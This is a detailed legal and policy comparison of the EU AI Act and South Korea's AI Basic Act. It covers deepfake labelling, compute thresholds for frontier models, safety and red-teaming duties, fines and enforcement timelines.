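Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling correction, are exempt.

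Under the EU AI Act, deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, although for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works they can do so in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work. They must also disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Deployers that use emotion recognition, where the Act permits it, must inform the people exposed to it. Deployers must give all this information no later than the first interaction or exposure.

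The EU defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Korean wording does not require the content to resemble anything that exists. A lifelike video of an invented person in an invented house would fall under Article 31(3) in South Korea, but whether it meets the EU definition is debatable.

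For app makers, the main difference is the type of mark required. The EU requires a machine-readable mark on all kinds of generated content, while South Korea requires a perceptible one on deepfakes. A video app available in both places therefore needs to put a hidden watermark on every generated video and a visible mark, such as a logo, on those that look real.

Park points out that South Korea requires advance notice for more products than the EU does, because its rule covers all generative and high-impact AI, not only systems that interact directly with people. But once the EU's high-risk rules apply, deployers there will also have to inform workers and people subject to decisions.

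### The EU's dates, guidelines and code

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave extra time for only one part of Article 50. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form. From August, newer systems had to mark their output, and the duties on chatbots and deepfakes applied to everyone. According to the law firm COBALT, companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

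On 20 July 2026, the European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) left formal adoption until all the translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. COBALT and other law firms nevertheless write that the Commission adopted the guidelines on 20 July. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. Formal adoption has therefore probably taken place, although the page gives only the July date.

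The practical difference is small because the guidelines are not binding anyway. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the Commission intends them to shape how national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules.

The AI Office's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling came out on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code says that providers should generally use several layers of machine-readable marking, and that deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts. Layers are useful because a single mark is easy to lose. For example, a screenshot does not copy the original file's metadata, but it may preserve a watermark in the pixels.

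### One political video under both laws

Suppose company A trains a video model and company B builds a phone app on it. A person, C, uses the app to make a realistic video in which a real election candidate admits to taking a bribe. C downloads the video and posts it on social media.

In the EU, B is the provider of the AI system and must make sure the video carries a machine-readable mark. B can use watermarking that A has built into the model, but remains responsible for the result. A has the same duty only if it also supplies an AI system of its own, because Article 50(2) applies to systems, not models.

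In the EU, the duty to disclose depends on why C made the video. If C works for a campaign, an advertising agency or a news site, that organisation is a deployer and must tell viewers that the video is artificial. If C is a private citizen acting for personal reasons, C is not a deployer and has no duty under Article 50. An unpaid supporter who posts at a campaign's request is harder to classify.

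In South Korea, B must tell C in advance that the app uses generative AI. B must also keep a perceptible mark on the video throughout playback.

A's position is less clear. Eichen writes that the transparency duties fall only on the operator that provides the service to users, which would exclude A. Shin & Kim agree in general terms, but in their example of software that makes film actors look younger, they apply the duties to both the technology's developer and the company that offers it to film-makers. If A deals only with B, it probably has no labelling duty, but checking with MSIT would be sensible.

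C has no duty under the AI Basic Act, even when working for a campaign. The Act binds those who provide AI products or services, and C provides only a video. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and classify that person as a user. By the same reasoning, a film studio that puts AI-generated effects in a film is a user, and a streaming service that shows the film is not bound either. The Act provides no basis for penalizing C for cropping out B's logo before posting.

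| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model maker A | No marking duty for the model alone | Probably none if it supplies only B |
| App company B | Machine-readable mark | Advance notice to C; perceptible mark throughout the video |
| C, posting for a campaign | The campaign must disclose the deepfake | None |
| C, posting privately | None | None |

South Korea's rule works better when a private citizen posts a deepfake video without altering it, because viewers see the logo of the app that made it. In the EU, the same video might carry only a hidden mark. The EU's rule works better when someone posts the video for an organisation, because the organisation must disclose the deepfake even if the app's marks are gone.

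In this example, South Korean election law fills much of the gap in the AI Basic Act. Since January 2024, the Public Official Election Act has banned anyone from making or posting deepfakes for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, and has required labels on them at other times. The gap therefore matters more for realistic videos on other subjects, such as a flood that never happened.

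### Cropped logos and unnecessary notices

Korean startups have argued that the labelling rules go too far and could slow innovation, as PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports. KoreaTechDesk also reports concern that an "AI-generated" label makes creative work seem less valuable. In The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, MSIT replies that watermarks are "a minimum safety measure" against deepfake misuse and follow a global trend. The ministry promised to keep refining the guideline during the grace period.

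The guideline already addresses some of the creators' concern, since it treats film studios and artists as users and relaxes the marking requirements for artistic works. The startups have a better case, because the companies that build AI tools have to do the marking. ITIF objects that labelling, like the law's other procedural duties, is likely to add more paperwork than accountability. That is a fair criticism of a disclosure in the terms of use, but less so of a logo on a fake video, which viewers can see.

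Park objects that many notices go to people who already know. He argues that someone who opens an image generator does not need to be told that AI will make the image, and he sees no good reason for the extra notice that accompanies machine-readable marks. The exception for obvious cases partly addresses his objection, and he acknowledges that the rules on exported files shift the focus from the user to third parties who might be deceived. That leaves mostly a message at download, which achieves little, though it takes little effort to provide.

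Park's objection is more serious for high-impact AI, where the notice goes to, for example, a hospital that already knows it is using AI, and not to the patient. He would require deployers to inform affected persons, as EU law does.

Park also points out that anyone can remove a visible mark by cropping an image or trimming a clip. The Korean rule on deepfake videos deals with trimming, because the logo stays on screen throughout, but someone can still crop out a logo in a corner. Park would drop the requirement for visible watermarks and rely on invisible ones, which developers would add and platforms would detect under a voluntary scheme. He accepts that the technology is still maturing. Until platforms check for hidden marks, a visible logo is the only mark most viewers will notice.

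Invisible marks depend on platforms in the EU as well. Neither Article 31 nor Article 50 requires platforms to look for them. A Korean bill described by Digital Today would require large platforms to support watermarks and help prevent people from removing or forging them.

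## What does each law ask of the most powerful models?

Both laws have separate rules for developers of the largest models, to address dangers that labeling videos doesn't, such as a model helping someone break into a power company's network. Both identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and South Korea's is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

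### Estimating training compute

Developers measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the whole training run. Some English accounts of the Korean rule, including Eichen's, wrongly add "per second", which would make the figure a speed.

A language model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. This gives the usual estimate:

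training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the Korean one. The example is close to Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. To reach the Korean threshold, a company would have to train the same 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens.

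Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters, and only those count in the formula. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, below both thresholds.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act refers to the cumulative computation used for learning, without listing what that includes.

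### South Korea's three conditions

Under Article 24(1) of the Enforcement Decree, the safety duties apply to an AI system if:

- its training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOPs
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

A system must meet all three conditions. Eichen states this explicitly, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) joins the conditions with "and". On the third condition, Shin & Kim mention only fundamental rights, as does *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, but Park and Eichen also include life and safety.

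The government, not the National Assembly, added the last two conditions by decree. In Park's translation, Article 32 covers any AI system at or above the compute standard and lets the decree set only that standard. A court could ask whether the decree may narrow the duty this way, but a developer would have no reason to bring the case.

Whether a model meets the second condition can also change over time. A model that is state of the art at release may be ordinary two years later, and it would then presumably drop out of the category even though it could do just as much harm. Article 32 has no confirmation procedure like the one for high-impact AI, so a developer in doubt would have to try the ministry's help desk.

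South Korea took this part of its law from the United States at least as much as from the EU. MSIT referred to the American 10²⁶ standard when it explained the decree. Park traces Article 32 partly to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its successor took effect in January 2026. Unlike the Korean rule, that law and the EU threshold cover only general-purpose models.

### The EU's presumption

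Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs meets this test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the extra duties for systemic-risk models remain if the Commission disagrees.

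The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The mixture-of-experts model at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could therefore have the same duties as a model trained with ten times as much compute.

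In South Korea, a model below the compute threshold would have no safety duties under Article 32, however capable it was. MSIT has no power to designate such a model, although *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would let the state designate dangerous ones. Enough compute is normally all it takes to put a model in the EU category, while in South Korea the model must also meet other conditions.

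### How many models cross each line?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOPs by June 2025, and the number has almost certainly grown since.

Far fewer models have crossed the Korean compute threshold. Park cites Epoch AI's March 2026 estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but warns that such figures are speculative. The Korean government has taken a different view. When the decree was still a draft, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model at home or abroad met the threshold, though the government expected some to appear. On the day the Act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria.

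The compute test would explain that belief only if Epoch AI's estimates were too high by a factor of nearly four for GPT-4.5 and five for Grok 4. The other conditions might explain part of it, since GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was arguably no longer state of the art eleven months later. Grok 4 is harder to explain. MSIT may not have wanted to rely on outside estimates, but it does not seem to have given a reason.

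MSIT does not appear to have confirmed any model as covered since then. One obvious candidate is Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. 서 (2026) reports in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* that President Lee Jae-myung told ministries in July to prepare as if South Korea would lose access to it. A model this important to national security would seem to meet the second and third conditions, so the open question is its training compute.

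No Korean model reaches 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Park. The government is funding four teams to build foundation models. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has put models from all four on its list of notable models, but inclusion indicates recognition, not size. The number of chips is a better guide to size. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July that each team receives 753 Nvidia B200 chips, and that South Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000.

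A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The training times below assume that a team gets 40 per cent of that in practice, which is fairly typical.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs (EU) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs (South Korea) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 753 | Nearly 6 months | More than 4½ years |
| 10,000 | About 2 weeks | A little over 4 months |

These figures are rough, since the teams may have their own chips and could train at lower precision. But they suggest Article 32 will apply only to foreign developers, most of them American, unless the government gives Korean teams far more computing power.

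### What the developers must do

In the EU, Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in addition to the documentation and the summary of training content. The policy must respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, which they can express through, for instance, a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Basic Act has no equivalent. In South Korea, the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model in the example would face only the rules for generative AI and, depending on its use, those for high-impact AI.

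Article 55 of the EU AI Act additionally requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 32 of the Korean Act requires developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. Eichen describes the details in MSIT's guideline.

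| Subject | EU, models with systemic risk | South Korea, under MSIT's guideline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact with the regulator | Notice within two weeks | Documents within three months of determining that the system qualifies |
| Testing | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Red-team testing, research and past incidents, with quarterly updates |
| Risk reduction | Mitigation of systemic risks at EU level | Mitigation plans, then a repeat assessment to see if they worked |
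| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 24 hours, again within 7 days and on resolution within 15 |
| Security | Protection of the model and the hardware it runs on | Part of risk management |

Adversarial testing and red-teaming are much the same. In both, testers try to make the model do something harmful, such as explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The Korean guideline adds that the people who assess risks should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and that greater risks should need higher-level approval.

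The Korean reporting deadlines are stricter, but what they apply to is less clear. The guideline defines a safety incident as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, and Eichen lists "harmful or illegal outputs" among the examples. A chatbot with a hundred million users probably produces some of those every day, and the developer has 24 hours to decide which are significant. Park's criticism that the guideline's obligations are broad and ambiguous is fair on this point.

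The guideline's legal force is also uncertain. For high-impact AI, Article 34 lets MSIT recommend detailed measures but not impose them. Under Article 32(3), by contrast, the minister "shall determine and publicly notify" how developers must carry out their duties and submit their results. A requirement could therefore bind a developer if it is in that notice, but not if it appears only in the guideline.

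The duties fall on the developer that trained the system, not on companies that offer services based on it. But a company that substantially modifies the system can become subject to them. Eichen's examples include changing the architecture, fine-tuning that alters the system's risks, and retraining at least a third of its parameters (the article has "retaining", presumably a typo). Building the system into high-impact AI also counts. A small firm that adds a covered model to a diagnostic tool for hospitals could therefore take on duties written for the world's largest AI companies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a narrower test, under which a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Hardly any company that adapts a frontier model uses that much compute.

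The EU and California both imposed safety obligations on frontier AI before South Korea did, although Jie reports that Korean officials described theirs as a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's. Jie also contrasts a Korean law based on technical thresholds with an EU law based on uses, which leaves out the EU's rules on models.

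### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its much longer chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

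A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. By the time it releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report on the tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It should normally use outside evaluators too. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

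Signing the code is voluntary. Only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, although Park writes that the code may do so too. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other providers can expect more requests for information.

The first list of signatories to the code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Korean developer was on the list.

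For the first year the AI Office could not penalise a provider that ignored the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and require access to a model, including its source code, for these evaluations. The Commission can fine providers, require them to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

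MSIT can investigate developers too, but Article 32 does not require them to let the ministry test a model. The ministry will therefore judge a model's dangers largely from what the developer submits, which it will seldom investigate during the grace period.

### Does training compute still measure the right thing?

Park thinks South Korea should reconsider its threshold, because a model's abilities now depend as much on the computation it uses to answer a question as on its training. A developer can let a model reason for an hour, or have it make a hundred attempts at a problem and keep the best, without adding to its training compute.

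Park cites an experiment by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which extra run-time computation let a model outperform one 14 times its size on some problems. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, a model trained with about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, below both laws' thresholds, could beat a model at the Korean one on those problems. On the hardest questions, additional training helped more. Modern reasoning models also learn to use long reasoning through further training, and that computation counts toward the thresholds. The objection therefore weakens the case for relying on training compute alone, but the measure still has some value.

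ITIF also complains about the paperwork that compute thresholds create. The complaint seems less persuasive here because the rule affects a handful of the world's richest developers, though it would matter more if the duties spread to small firms that modify those developers' models.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. A company has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until training is well advanced. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover. A compute threshold also exempts most universities and startups without anyone having to examine their models. On the assumptions used above, reaching 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost more than 90 million dollars at three dollars an hour.

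The same calculation gives about 9 million dollars for the EU threshold, which many startups could afford. That is a good reason to let regulators revise it and consider other evidence. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, designate a capable model below it, and accept that a model above it is harmless. The two Korean conditions that do not concern compute can exclude a large model but cannot bring in a small one. The Korean government could lower its threshold by decree, but at 10²⁵ FLOPs the duties might begin to apply to the models it is paying Korean companies to build.

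## What are the penalties, and how likely are they?

South Korea's maximum fine is KRW 30 million (about $20,000), whether a developer breaks the safety rules for the most powerful models or a startup doesn't tell users its chatbot is AI. The EU sets its maximum fines partly as a share of worldwide turnover, so a large company could owe hundreds of millions of euros. Fines have been unlikely so far under both laws because MSIT is holding off on imposing them in South Korea and many of the EU's enforcement powers are new.

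### What can lead to a Korean fine

Article 43(1) of the AI Basic Act provides for a fine in three cases, which BKL, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, lists in a note on the draft Enforcement Decree:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a local representative, if the operator is a foreign company that needs one
- disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a breach

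Failing to label AI output does not directly lead to a fine. Shin & Kim and DLA Piper both explain that a missing label leads to a corrective order. MSIT can fine the operator only if the operator ignores that order.

An operator that adds a missing label when MSIT tells it to pays no fine, but some press accounts leave out this step. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) reported that someone who fails to label AI content could face a fine of up to 30 million won, and PYMNTS, an American business news site, reported the same, citing Reuters. The amount is right, but "someone" is too broad, because people who only use an AI tool have no labelling duty. The Korean news outlet AJP was more accurate, giving missing notices and missing representatives as its examples.

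For most other breaches, MSIT also has to issue an order before it can impose a fine. This applies, for example, if a company sells high-impact AI without a risk management plan or a frontier developer never sends MSIT its safety results.

MSIT can immediately fine an app maker for giving no advance notice, even though a line in the terms of use might have been enough. Somewhat oddly, it cannot immediately fine the same company for letting users export realistic fake videos of politicians without a logo, which could do far more harm.

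### The EU's fines

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the current Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which has three levels of fines. Article 101 adds a separate one for providers of general-purpose models.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including labelling | €15 million | 3% |
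| False, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a large company is a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and meet a financial limit, it is whichever is lower, in practice almost always the percentage. For a prohibited practice or a missing label, a large company's maximum is the fixed amount until its turnover reaches €500 million, and the percentage above that.

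The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these amounts but extended part of the relief for small companies to "small mid-caps". These companies are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Their maximum fine is now the lower figure for all violations except prohibited practices.

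For a small mid-cap with a yearly turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for a missing label fell from €15 million to €3 million. The maximum for selling one of the banned "nudification" apps is still €35 million.

The amendment also allows fines at the €15 million or 3 per cent level for breaking two rules on cooperation in the supply chain. For example, if a customer turns a company's chatbot into a high-risk hiring tool, the company may have to give the customer the information it needs to comply, and can now be fined for refusing.

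The EU Act treats providers of general-purpose models more strictly in two respects. They can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover for giving false information, rather than 1 per cent, and Article 101 has no lower maximum for small companies. A model startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, although the fine must be proportionate and the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, on its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission must also take into account commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

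### A missing label at four company sizes

The table shows the most a company could have to pay if it sells a video app in both markets and leaves out the marks that each law requires. The Korean figure assumes that the company has also ignored an order from MSIT. It is converted at about 1,760 won to the euro, based on the exchange rates in Semafor's article of 23 January 2026, so 30 million won is roughly €17,000.

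| Company's worldwide turnover | EU maximum | Korean maximum | EU maximum compared with Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €200,000 (small company) | €6,000 | €17,000 | About a third |
| €2 million (small company) | €60,000 | €17,000 | About 3.5 times |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | €17,000 | About 180 times |
| €10 billion (large company) | €300 million | €17,000 | About 17,600 times |

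The largest company takes in €17,000, the Korean maximum, in less than a minute. For the company with €2 million, that is nearly 1 per cent of a year's turnover, which is noticeable but probably not ruinous. Below a turnover of about €570,000, the Korean maximum is higher than the EU one.

Semafor's comparison of 30 million won with €15 million or 3 per cent of revenue is therefore fair for large companies but misleading for small ones. Many of the Korean startups that worry about the AI Basic Act would face EU fines of tens of thousands of euros for the same mistake.

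These are maximums, and actual EU fines will usually be lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, what the company gained from it, and whether the company reported it and helped fix it. For example, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would not pay the maximum of €300 million for forgetting to mark one type of file for a week.

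### Investigations and stop orders in South Korea

According to Shin & Kim, MSIT can open a fact-finding investigation under the Act when it suspects a breach or receives a report or complaint. AJP reports that MSIT can carry out on-site inspections. If it finds a breach, it can issue suspension or corrective orders under Article 40, according to *The Basic AI Act*, Venture Square's guide for startups. The law firm Cooley writes that MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

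For a successful service, an order like this is a much bigger threat than the fine. A service that earns €1 million a day would lose more than €17,000 in its first half hour offline.

The AI Basic Act's penalty for ignoring a suspension order is weak, because the company faces the same maximum fine of 30 million won. MSIT could presumably issue another order and fine the company again, but Shin & Kim list no penalty that grows with each day of delay. Most Korean companies would obey anyway, since they depend on the domestic market and on good relations with the ministry, but a large foreign company with no office in South Korea has less reason to.

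### Inspections, daily penalties and withdrawal in the EU

National market surveillance authorities can investigate most AI systems and have them taken off the market. The AI Office has these powers over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also has them over systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems of the first kind, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

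In these cases, the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices for as long as the inspection requires. They can order a company to give them access to an AI system and explain how it works. If a company breaks the rules, the AI Office can also make it pay the full cost of the investigation, including staff time.

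For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches that Article 99 does not list, such as failing to support AI literacy. For other companies, the penalty for that failure depends on national law.

If a company still refuses to comply with an information request, an inspection or a corrective order, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the penalty could be nearly €1.4 million for each day of refusal, about 80 times South Korea's maximum fine.

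Corrective measures include withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers, and recall, which requires the provider to take back or disable copies that customers already have. Losing access to the EU market could hurt a company that mainly sells AI more than any fine. Removing the system from the market would also protect people immediately, which a fine does not.

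Companies have several chances to avoid a penalty. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, such as adding watermarks by a certain date, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case, though it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the AI Office imposes.

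Authorities in both South Korea and the EU can order a company to correct a mistake before fining it, but EU authorities can also order the correction and impose the fine at the same time.

### South Korea's grace period

In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, the ministry had extended the grace period to investigations and corrective orders. Digital Today reports that the government wanted to soften the impact of regulation because of concern that the Act could hold back the Korean AI industry.

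The law still applies during the grace period, so a company that ignores its duties is breaking it even if MSIT does nothing. If the breach is still going on when the grace period ends, the company would presumably risk an order or a fine.

MSIT has kept an exception for very unusual cases, which Shin & Kim describe as serious social issues, including loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration writes that investigations and fines are generally on hold except in exceptional cases, which suggests that MSIT could fine a company as well as investigate it in those cases.

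A death linked to a high-impact system would clearly be serious enough for the exception, while an unlabeled advertisement would not. A hiring tool that had rejected women for months is harder to classify. Discrimination violates human rights, but MSIT might not regard the case as a serious social issue until it became public. The exception therefore depends a good deal on the ministry's judgment and probably on press attention.

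The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027. MSIT promised "at least" one year, so it can extend the period.

### Investigations and fines so far

It is unclear whether any authority has issued an order or fine under either law, but circumstances make fines unlikely in South Korea and large fines unlikely in the EU.

In South Korea, a fine would have been an exception to MSIT's policy. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported in October that the country's first-year focus on guidance over punishment was drawing attention as a model for other countries. According to the headline, this is the view of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which has an interest in mild enforcement.

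In the EU, national authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited practices since August 2025, but some member states set theirs up late. The Commission's power to fine model providers and the labelling duties both took effect on 2 August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*). The Commission has to give a provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before fining it, so a fine within the first four months would have been unusually fast. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties cannot begin until December 2027, when those duties take effect.

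The EU's enforcement record should become easier to follow. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and any penalty, and member states must report their fines to the Commission every year.

South Korea's first fines will probably be for failing to notify users or appoint a representative. MSIT can impose these fines without first issuing an order, and the breaches are easy to prove. An official can check in a few minutes whether a chatbot tells users that it is AI, whereas judging a risk management plan takes expertise and time.

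### Should the fines be light or heavy?

The case for light fines is strongest where companies cannot tell what the law requires. Lawyers still disagree about whether an insurer's pricing tool or a bank's own loan software is high-impact. A heavy fine would punish a company for guessing wrong, while a corrective order would specify what to change. ITIF argues that blunt rules could constrain innovation. Large fines would make that worse, since a cautious startup might drop a useful product to avoid the risk. The Future of Privacy Forum calls Korea's approach to enforcement "moderate".

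Sangeun Lee's article *S. Korea* (2025), in the business daily Hankyung, reports that critics objected to the draft decree's limited scope and delayed penalties. One complaint was that AI would be "effectively unregulated".

Their best argument is that South Korea's fines give companies no reason to comply before they are ordered to. Suppose that adding labels would cost a company €1 million. In South Korea, it can wait for an order, comply then and pay no fine. Concern for its reputation might make it act earlier, but only if customers would notice the missing labels. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Even if authorities imposed only a tenth of that, a 1 in 30 chance of being caught would be enough to justify the cost of the labels.

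Heavier fines would not help people whom AI has already harmed, because the money does not go to them. 김 reports that at the November seminar in Seoul, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized South Korea for lacking adequate procedures to decide who is responsible and compensate victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

The argument about uncertainty justifies warning companies before fining them for breaches of the high-impact duties, at least for the first few years. It is much weaker for deepfakes, because the operator knows it has to put a logo on the video. It also doesn't justify the same low maximum for every company. South Korea could set the maximum fine as a percentage of turnover for large companies and keep the 30 million won limit for small ones, which would leave startups no worse off than they are now.

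## What has the EU postponed, and was it because of the United States?

The EU has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. Almost everything else in the Act started on time. No public evidence shows that the United States caused the delay, though American officials and companies pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, and in November 2025 a senior EU official said the EU was discussing the Act with the Trump administration. The EU also had its own reasons for a delay, which are easier to verify.

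### The EU timetable

The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the last date, which comes from the amending regulation.

| Date | What starts or falls due | Postponed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, AI literacy | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties | No |
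| 2 August 2026 | Duties on chatbots, deepfakes and marking; enforcement of the rules on models | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | New rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | By four months |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox | By a year |
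| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III | By 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | By a year |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | No |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, including one for companies that build products on someone else's model. By then more than 180 organisations had signed the code of practice on marking AI content. The Commission said enforcement would depend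 on member states naming their authorities, a year after the deadline for doing so, and giving them enough resources. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the newest bans took effect on 2 December.

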